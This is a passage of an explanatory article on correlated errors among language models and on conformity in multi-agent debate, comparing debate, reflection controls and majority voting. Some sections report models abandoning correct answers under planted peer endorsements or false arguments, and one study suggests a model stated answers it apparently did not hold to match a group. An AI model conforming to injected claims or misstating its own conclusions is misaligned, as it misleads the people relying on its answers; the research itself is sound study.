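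Whether two particular models share a developer is a poor guide to how often they err together. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

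Some of this similarity may come from the questions and not the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But the difficulty estimates came from the models' results, so a question counted as hard if these models tended to miss it. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlation emerged once they added models from other developers.

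Someone who wants to know if two models share training should adjust the correlation between their errors for question difficulty, using a varied set of models. When judging a unanimous answer, it is generally better to leave the correlation unadjusted, because the reader doesn't know whether the question is one of the hard ones.

### Asking one model many times

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get more votes, but it adds the least information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this with questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Copies of a model varied almost independently around their own average for a question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But that average was often wrong, and the copies' errors across questions typically had a correlation of 0.91. Repeated sampling therefore averages out the scatter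 but leaves the error the copies share.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how misleading a model's consistency can be. Participants in a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult four-option science questions, repeating each question 50 times. The full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions but slightly more accurate. Some of the consistency may have come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the small sample makes that estimate very uncertain.

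These models date from April 2025 and weren't trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to current ones. Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate. When Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Some questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a faulty answer key.

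Copies of a model also make the same choices when there is no right answer. In Anthropic's experiments, agents in several runs of a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

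The agents in the last two experiments could communicate, so those matches don't reliably measure how often they would agree without communicating. Anthropic also expects more variety in the real world, where agents will have different contexts and won't all be Claudes. Still, if one agent misjudges a situation, its copies will probably misjudge it too, so an operator who runs ten of them shouldn't treat their agreement as ten independent opinions.

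### Hard questions, faulty keys and shared misconceptions

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, rearranged the correlation formula to split shared error into two parts:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that independent systems would have, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. In the earlier example with 100 questions, each part contributes 9 percentage points. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations, and also found that each part made up about half. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activations, that share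 rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models can reduce the overlap more than choosing more varied ones, because it shrinks the first part as well.

The formula doesn't show what causes the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues suspect it comes from claims that are hard for every model, including popular misconceptions. A faulty answer key can also produce correlation. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, but the key is wrong on 5% of the questions. On those questions, both systems will usually give the right answer and the evaluator will mark both wrong. This produces a correlation of 0.25, which would put the ceiling at four effective votes even though the systems' errors are independent.

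Questions that nearly every system misses in the same way are therefore the first to check by hand. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions in a large test on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. For six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, and faulty keys don't explain most shared error. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error* flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

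Once the answer key is sound, the wrong answers help to distinguish a hard question from a shared misconception. Systems that don't know the answer will tend to give different wrong answers, and the user can take the disagreement as a warning, but systems that share a misconception will give the same wrong answer. On the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, the judges all chose the same wrong label 29 times and split between the two wrong labels 22 times. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%.

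Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that works without an answer key. For example, an evaluator asks two models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which claim is true. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and the test could certify 2% to 11% as false. It missed the cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because without a key these look the same as two correct answers.

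## Measuring how much one message changes another system's answer

After measuring how often the systems make the same mistakes on their own, an evaluator should measure how their answers change when they read one another's messages. Suppose an agent first answers C, reads that four others chose B, and then answers B too. The other agents' answers may have caused the switch, but the agent might also have switched if someone had simply asked it to think again.

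### Rerunning the agent without the message

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask each agent the question alone and record its first answer.
2. Show the agent its own first answer and ask it to reconsider, without showing it anything from the others. This is the reflection control.
3. Go back to the same first answer and ask again, this time adding the other agents' answers but not their reasons.
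4. Go back once more and add both the answers and the reasons.

The last three runs are separate, so the agent in step 4 has no memory of step 3. If they shared one conversation, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a late change came from the reasons or from the answers the agent had already seen. The evaluator compares the three results for the same agent and question. If the agent keeps C in the control but switches to B after seeing the peers' answers, those answers probably caused the change. If it also switches in the control, the evaluator has little reason to attribute the change to the peers.

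The request to the agent should be worded identically in all three runs. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 difficult science questions. It changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If an experiment used the first wording in the control and the second in the peer runs, the effect of the wording would be mistaken for the influence of the peers.

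### Why a changed answer isn't always conformity

Hao and colleagues ran the full design with five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The copies received identical prompts at the least random setting, yet they disagreed on 1,048 questions. The later runs covered only these disputed questions. Eight had missing data, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question:

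| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer in the reflection control | 1,923 (37%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept it in the control, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 (18%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept it in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasons | 487 (9%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
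| Kept it in all three runs | 1,687 (32%) | | | |
| Did something else | 143 (3%) | | | |

After seeing the peers' answers, agents changed their own in 2,436 cases, or 47%. Counting all of these changes as conformity would overstate it, because in 1,342 of the cases the agent also changed its answer in the control, and in another 134 it moved to an answer that no peer had given. The remaining 960 are 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer in the control.

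Subtracting the control's 37% from the 47% doesn't measure the peers' influence either, because seeing others' answers can also lead an agent to keep its own. In 581 cases, an agent that changed its answer in the control kept it in the run with peers. The subtraction offsets these cases against the ones in which agents switched, leaving a difference of only 10 percentage points. For another model, Qwen3-Plus, the result would be negative, since it changed 74% of its answers in the control and only 48% after seeing its peers' answers. Yet it adopted a peer's answer in about 39% of the cases where it had kept its first answer in the control.

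The 29.3% is an imperfect measure too. GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt, so some agents that kept their answer in a single control run would have changed it in another. Some of the 960 may therefore have switched to a peer's answer by chance. Repeating the control several times would show how often this happens. The 37% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o changes its answer in general, because it comes only from questions on which the copies had already disagreed.

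Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. So seeing the peers' answers did slightly more good than harm. Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models and three other question sets, and corrections were always at least as common as new errors, but only the main GPT-4o sample was large enough to rule out an even split between the two.

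### What the peers' answers and reasons added

An agent that starts out wrong can adopt the right answer only if a peer has it. Among the wrong agents that kept their answer in the control, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% had a majority of correct peers. Hao and colleagues therefore compared the agents that started out right with only those wrong agents that had at least one correct peer. They adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer, since an agent with more support is less likely to switch. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, and 24% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. When they also saw their peers' reasons, the figures were 40% and 32%.

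That advantage disappeared when only one agent had the right answer. In the 98 cases of this kind, 68% of those agents switched to a wrong answer after seeing their peers' answers, and 96% did so after reading their peers' reasons.

Agents were much more likely to correct a wrong answer when more of the peer answers they saw were right. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed four peer answers, chosen by the researchers, to each of 250 agents that had started out wrong. When none of the four was correct, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. That share rose to 14% with one correct answer, 61% with two, and 89% with three.

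Reading one another's reasons made individual agents more accurate but didn't improve the group's decision. On the disputed questions, agents were right 37% of the time at first, 42% after reflection, 44% after seeing the answers and 46% after seeing the reasons. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after reflection alone and after the agents read the reasons. Compared with reflection, reading the reasons changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on 107 others.

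Better individual answers don't necessarily change the result of a vote. If three of five agents already have the right answer and a fourth joins them, average accuracy goes up but the majority answer stays the same. Exchanging reasons also used 57% more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). So for copies of GPT-4o, asking each to reconsider alone gave an equally good verdict for less money. Any agreement among those answers is also easier to interpret, because no agent had copied from another.

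Bad reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues had a single peer give GPT-4o a wrong answer in 500 cases, chosen from questions on which it had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time. When the peer added two paragraphs of empty text, claiming for example that the option suited the context of the question, this rose to 78%. A false argument specific to the question raised it to 87%. Two newer models were harder to persuade. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the bare answer 20% of the time, the one with empty text 12%, and the one with a false argument 37%. For Qwen3-Plus the figures were 23%, 36% and 54%. The false argument was the most persuasive version for all three models. Because of how the researchers chose the cases, these rates don't apply to ordinary debates.

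### Does the message need an author?

Comparing a peer run with the reflection control can show that the peers' answers had an effect. It can't show whether it mattered that peers had given them. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by inserting six lines asserting the same wrong answer and changing only who appeared to be speaking:

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers it abandoned |
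|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer in them | 20% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 67% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79% |

Most of the effect remained when the answer wasn't attributed to anyone. Attributing it to unnamed people weakened the effect, while attributing it to experts strengthened it. Presenting the answer as a retrieved reference also strengthened the effect, and 80% of correct answers changed. Even when the answer appeared inside a "corrupted log", 68% changed. When the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, only 15% changed, so the models weren't simply reacting to an interruption.

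These were small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. But the result supports including more than agents' messages in the graph of possible influence, because a stray answer in a search result or log file may change an agent's answer as much as a message from another agent would. It is also a reason to use the word "conformity" cautiously, since an agent that adopts a peer's answer may be responding to the text in its prompt rather than to the fact that others hold that view.

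### From Asch to current commercial models

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put each participant in a group whose other members were secretly working for him, and asked the group to compare the lengths of lines. The others all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Many participants went along at least some of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this set-up into BenchForm, an early benchmark for conformity in AI models. It has 3,299 reasoning questions. The model first answers each one alone. In the other runs, six scripted agents answer before it does. Weng and colleagues calculate the conformity rate as

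conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong with peers) / (questions right alone)

When the six agents all gave a wrong answer, the rate was 24% for GPT-4o, 10% for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 95% for the small Qwen2-7B. When the agents had first answered several other questions correctly, the rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama.

In another test, the six agents first gave wrong answers and then a correct one. Llama 3.1 rejected the correct answer on 43% of the questions it had got right alone. Weng and colleagues call this a conformity rate too, but the peers' messages had led the model to disagree with the group, apparently because the group had been wrong before.

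BenchForm has no reflection control, so its rates may include questions the model would have missed on a second attempt even without peers. Its 24% rate for GPT-4o is probably too high for this reason. All eleven models in the benchmark date from 2023 or 2024.

Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 answers that changed once peers were present. Llama3-70B acknowledged its peers' influence in 63% of cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 3%. Asking an agent whether it was influenced therefore can't replace running it again without the message.

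Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested larger and more recent commercial models. Each model had to follow a chain of three facts through a computer log to find an ID. Every prompt also contained a wrong ID, presented as a preliminary guess. In some runs the prompt added that two, three or five named AI reviewers had unanimously agreed on the wrong ID. No reviewers actually took part. The researchers surrounded this task with text from three existing benchmarks, and accuracy changed as follows when the prompt mentioned two reviewers:

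| Surrounding text | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues (SWE-bench) | 100% → 23% | 100% → 83% | 100% → 100% |
| Assistant tasks (GAIA) | 100% → 43% | 97% → 59% | 100% → 100% |
| Conversations (Multi-Challenge) | 98% → 9% | 87% → 59% | 52% → 50% |

The wrong ID appeared with or without the reviewers, so this experiment includes the kind of control that Hu and Qu recommend. Without reviewers, the models adopted the wrong ID in at most 2% of runs, so it did matter to the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini that others seemed to endorse the answer. Hu and Qu's small models may be more easily swayed by text alone, although they also read the wrong answer six times and without the warning that it was only a guess.

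Adding reviewers didn't increase their effect. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the software texts was 23% with two reviewers and recovered to 37% with five. Accuracy also depended on the order in which the prompt named Claude and GPT. On the assistant tasks, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt named Claude before GPT, and 61% when it named GPT first.

Conformity explains only part of the lost accuracy. With the conversation texts, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single reviewer who had expressed no opinion. It adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those runs and mostly failed to settle on either ID. With two reviewers who supposedly agreed, it failed in 91% of runs but adopted the wrong ID in only 57%.

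The reviewers never caused Claude to adopt the wrong ID, so a recent model can resist this kind of pressure. But the task is artificial, and a statement that reviewers agree is a minimal form of peer influence. An agent in a real debate would also read arguments, which might persuade a model that ignores bare assertions.

### Has an agent that gives in changed its mind?

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which a person says what the group says while still disagreeing with it, from private acceptance, in which the person has come to agree. Neither adds independent support for the group's answer, but if an agent has only complied, the panel may contain more disagreement than its final answers show.

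A researcher can take a human participant aside afterwards and ask for a private answer. This is harder with an AI agent. If the researcher opens a fresh session, the agent hasn't read its peers' messages, so its answer only shows what it says without their influence. If the messages stay in the prompt, they may influence the private answer too.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) gave agents private views that opposed a group norm and then had them discuss the norm. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these agents did not voice their opposition. The agents had also been told to want to fit in, and told that most of the group disagreed with them. When YS removed both, the range was still 52% to 92%. But the agents were playing roles, and YS had supplied the private opinions they concealed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fully resisted Shehata and Li's reviewers, conformed 89.5% of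 the time here. A model's resistance on a factual task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a discussion of office policy.

Another approach is to compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer. Shehata and Li scored how many of the three necessary facts GPT-5.4 cited, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). With two reviewers and the software texts, it averaged 3.4 but was right only 23% of the time. They conclude that the model often worked out the correct ID and then gave the wrong one to please the group. That may have happened in some runs, but the averages don't show how often. If every correct run scored 5, the failed runs averaged only about 2.9, which suggests that many cited some of the facts but not all three. With the assistant tasks and no reviewers, the model averaged 1.07 while getting every ID right, so it evidently doesn't always write down what it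 has worked out.

### Reading a premise that nobody stated

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models instead. They used statements that require two steps, such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". A model has to get from the church to Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge, and then from Spain to Madrid. An agent first completed the statement alone. If it was right, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completed the statement again. The words "Spain" and "Italy" never appeared in the conversation, so if Ni and Zou found Spain represented inside an agent that had just switched to Rome, the agent couldn't have copied it from there.

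To look for it, they used the Jacobian lens, a technique that Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The model converts the final list into a score for every word or piece of a word that it could produce next. The lens does a similar conversion at an earlier layer, after adjusting for the average effect of the remaining layers. This ranks the words that the model is inclined to produce at that point, including ones it never outputs.

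Ni and Zou measured how often the original bridge ranked in the top 100 of more than 128,000 entries, and subtracted how often an unrelated bridge did. A score of 0 means that the original bridge appeared no more often than the unrelated one, and the maximum is 1. They ran the test with the agent's own earlier answer visible, and then again with that answer hidden:

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, answer hidden | Bridge score |
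|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The bridge scores cover only agents that gave in. Three of the four models still clearly represented the bridge to their abandoned answer when that answer was visible, and all four did when it was hidden. Whether an agent could see its earlier answer also had a large effect on how often it gave in, so an experimenter should keep this the same in the reflection control and the peer runs. An agent that reads its peers' messages before giving any answer is a separate case.

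The scores don't show that the agents still believed their first answer. A person who reads "the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" will probably think of Spain whatever city they then name, and a model may likewise work out the bridge from the question without using it to answer. The agents that gave in also represented the bridge associated with the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.21 and 0.16 in the three models with clear traces, and it would be odd to conclude that they believed both answers.

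To see whether the bridge could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened it inside agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the bridge had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The bridge was still usable in the two Qwen models, which fits public compliance better than a complete change of mind. But a model that returns to its original answer after this intervention may not have privately held that answer beforehand.

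A low score doesn't prove acceptance either. When Ni and Zou instructed agents to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the original bridge almost vanished in three of the four models. The instruction gave those agents no reason to change their minds, but they may not have worked out an answer they weren't going to use.

All four are open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Ni and Zou also used only facts that each model could complete correctly in every step, which was 3% to 9% of the collection. Few of the agents that gave in were answering questions about capitals like the one above. Most of the evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

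The lens also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't normally provide for their commercial models. Even with that access, the lens wouldn't reliably have improved a panel's verdict. Ni and Zou had three copies of each model debate freely, used the lens to infer which answer each agent favoured internally, and took a vote on the inferred answers. After the first round of discussion, the agents' stated answers gave a slightly more accurate verdict than the inferred ones in all four models.

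## What repeated discussion does to a group's answers

Researchers began letting language models debate, hoping the models would catch one another's mistakes. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that most later experiments follow.

The early results were promising. Du and colleagues used copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate:

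| | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67% | 77% |
| One copy, after reconsidering | 72% | 75% |
| Majority vote of three copies | 69% | 81% |
| Three copies after debate | 82% | 85% |

In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do. Debate's four-point lead over voting in school maths is within the margin of error, but its lead in arithmetic is much larger. Du and colleagues noticed that the models were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

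A debate collects several agents' answers and lets the agents influence one another's answers. If the benefit comes mostly from collecting answers, a simple vote would provide it with less computation.

### A model of agents that count answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, devised a mathematical model to separate the two. Each agent holds a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of its total count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer from those.)

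In this model, discussion doesn't change how often an agent is right on average. Suppose an agent has a total count of S and gives the right answer with probability p, so its count for the right answer is Sp. It now reads n answers. If the agents that gave them are also right with probability p on average, the expected number of right answers among the n is np. The agent's expected chance of being right in the next round is therefore

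(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A single debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but across many debates the gains and losses cancel out because the agent counts wrong answers the same way as right ones.

Take three agents and a question with two options. Each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. After the first answers, each agent adds all three of them to its counts, for a new total of 8:

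| Right first answers | How often | Each agent's chance of being right next |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Two | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| One | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| None | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighted by how often each case occurs, each agent's average accuracy after one round of discussion is still 60%. But the agents have now all learned from the same three answers, so they are more likely to all be right or all be wrong. The chance that all three agree rises from 28.0% to 31.4%, and the chance that they agree on a wrong answer rises from 6.4% to 7.8%. The probability that a unanimous answer is right falls from 77% to 75%, and the accuracy of a majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8% to 64.2%.

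### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues then tested real models, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B and seven sets of questions. In the version of debate where every agent reads all the others, average accuracy was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Majority vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
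| Majority vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

After two rounds, debate beat a single agent on average, but voting on the agents' first answers did better still. For Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods scored about the same. There was also little difference between them with the larger Qwen2.5-32B and with GPT-4.

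Whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how the grading program finds an agent's answer in its text. Voting beat debate on school maths by 94% to 89% with Choi and colleagues' method, but debate won by 75% to 67% with Du and colleagues' method. A program that misses oddly formatted answers can penalise one procedure more than the other, which may explain part of debate's advantage in 2023.

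Individual accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as predicted, but on formal logic the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 49% in the first plotted round to 40% in the fifth. The largest change may have happened before the first plotted round. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of the arithmetic problems correctly, but the average debating agent was at 54% in the first plotted round, which suggests that most of the loss came with the first exchange.

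Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which agents could not change a correct answer once they had given it. This rule requires an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice, but it raised Qwen's score after five rounds from 71% to 83%. Some of that increase is luck, because the rule keeps correct guesses and lets the other agents keep guessing. In a more practical version, agents adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability each round. That brought the score to 76%, slightly below the score from a vote without debate.

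### What could make accuracy rise

The flat result depends on each agent reading answers from a group, itself included, that is on average as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read one another's answers meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line or a ring may not, because they see different answers and their chances of being right can diverge.

Even when agents only count answers, discussion can help or harm a group if some agents hold their views more firmly than others. The effect depends on whether the agents that are more often right are also harder to move. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and has a total count of 20, while another is right 50% of the time and has a total count of 2. If they exchange answers once, their average accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, because the less accurate agent moves further. If their counts are swapped, the average falls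 to 66%.

Real agents can evaluate the answers they read as well as count them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the model to include each agent's private criticism of what it has read. Expected accuracy rises if that criticism favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports the same result when agents attach a confidence to their answers and the more confident answers are more often right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival proof that debate can beat voting, which assumes that some response fits the truth strongly enough to improve the next round. These results are compatible with Choi and colleagues' theorem because they replace its assumption that agents treat right and wrong answers alike. The disagreement is about how well a given model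 can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a gain for debate over a vote when debate recovers a right answer that the majority missed, or finds one that no agent gave at first. They count a loss when debate abandons a right answer that the vote would have chosen. Qwen2.5-3B showed no gain from debate, as the counting model predicts, but the newer Qwen3-4B did, averaging 74.8% after debate compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the score rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate's lead is only 0.8 points.

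### When an agent decides to switch

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a reflection control in three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. In the control, each copy also went through three rounds but saw only its own previous response.

The 2,400 questions are divided equally among three categories: knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, though for many the answer is an expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. For the other 700, which include moral dilemmas and policy questions, the researchers could measure only whether agents changed position. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the 2,400 questions, and Batra and colleagues document no independent human check of their answers.

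To find out when an agent makes up its mind, they stopped it as soon as it had read the round's message and made it choose an option before it could write any reasoning. They then compared this forced answer with the one the agent went on to give. Among agents that changed their answer, the two matched this often:

| | After reading the others | In the reflection control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
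| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent switched answers during debate, it already had the new answer before it began to explain it. A detailed explanation in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that working through the argument caused the switch.

An agent that decides early may have recognised a good argument, since it had already read its peers' reasoning. Debate also differs from reflection in that a debating agent's new answer has usually already appeared in another agent's message, while a reflecting agent has to come up with one. Batra and colleagues did rule out one simple explanation, that the result depends on how much text comes before the forced answer. Adding neutral filler for Qwen left the gap between debate and reflection intact.

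### Answers, reasons and labels

To find out which part of a message sways an agent, Batra and colleagues showed it either the other agents' final answers alone or their reasoning with the final-answer line removed, and measured how each changed its odds of choosing a peer's answer over its own. For Qwen, the answers alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8 and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, reasoning accounts for 69% of the two effects added together. For Gemma, reasoning's share was 60%, and for Llama it was 66% on the moral questions.

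These shares probably overstate the effect of reasoning, since an argument usually makes clear which answer it supports even when the final answer is removed. In Llama and Gemma, the two effects don't add up to the effect of the complete message, so the shares don't divide the influence cleanly. Still, removing the final answers from the messages wouldn't stop agents from influencing one another.

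The label on a message also affects how much weight an agent gives it. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's own previous response and a peer's response without changing the text. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Real agents therefore give their own earlier answers extra weight, unlike the agents in the counting model, which treat all answers equally.

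In another test, the prompt described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and the peer's record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. A strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. The title of professor made almost no difference for Qwen or Llama but roughly doubled the odds for Gemma. All three models were less likely to adopt an answer from a professor with a poor record than from a peer with no description.

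Preferring a source with a good record is sensible, and accurate records could help a debate do better than the flat prediction. But the researchers made these records up, and the agents had no way to check them. Whoever writes the descriptions in a real debate can change its outcome, by mistake or on purpose.

### More agreement than accuracy

For the group results, Batra and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote on the first answers and with the reflection control. They used questions with a reference answer and fixed options, and only those on which every agent gave a readable answer:

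| Change in percentage points | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity in debate compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Qwen's accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2%, while its three agents all gave the same wrong answer on 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflection. Llama's three agents did so on 19.2% of questions after debate. Llama's overall accuracy rose only slightly, with a loss of 4 points on knowledge questions offset by a similar gain on safety questions.

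If the comparison includes unreadable answers, debate appears to gain about 3 points, because those answers are most common in the first round and count against the vote. Batra and colleagues also let agents write up to 2,048 tokens. Under the 512-token limit in Choi and colleagues' protocol, Qwen3.5-9B reached the limit before giving its answer in 28% to 50% of responses. If the older models were also cut off, that may explain some of debate's poor results in the earlier experiment.

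Most of the new agreement came from a minority joining the majority. When the first answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the majority's original answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the majority's original answer was wrong, debate ended with all three agents agreeing on it 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in the reflection control.

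Batra and colleagues extended the debate to twelve rounds on 600 questions. When the first answers differed, 94% to 99% of the groups ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. This is much stronger convergence than the counting model produces. In that model, the three agents in the worked example would go from a split to unanimity only about 35% of the time, however many rounds they continued. The figure would stay below half even if their starting counts were tiny, so that each new answer moved them as far as possible. Real agents are evidently much more willing to switch to a two-to-one majority than they would be if they just added two votes to a tally.

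The number of effective votes fell accordingly. On these disputed questions, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 votes after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. The reflection figures are relatively high partly because the researchers chose questions on which the agents had disagreed. On all questions with a reference answer, the agents were worth 1.07 votes after three rounds of debate and 1.27 to 1.62 after three rounds of reflection.

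Agents that all accept one decisive argument will be right together, so a figure near 1 doesn't prove that debate made the answers worse. But if almost every debate ends in unanimity, unanimity in a particular debate is little evidence that its answer is right. When Qwen debated all 600 questions for twelve rounds, 99.3% of the groups ended unanimous, so there is hardly more reason to trust one of those unanimous verdicts than Qwen's average verdict.

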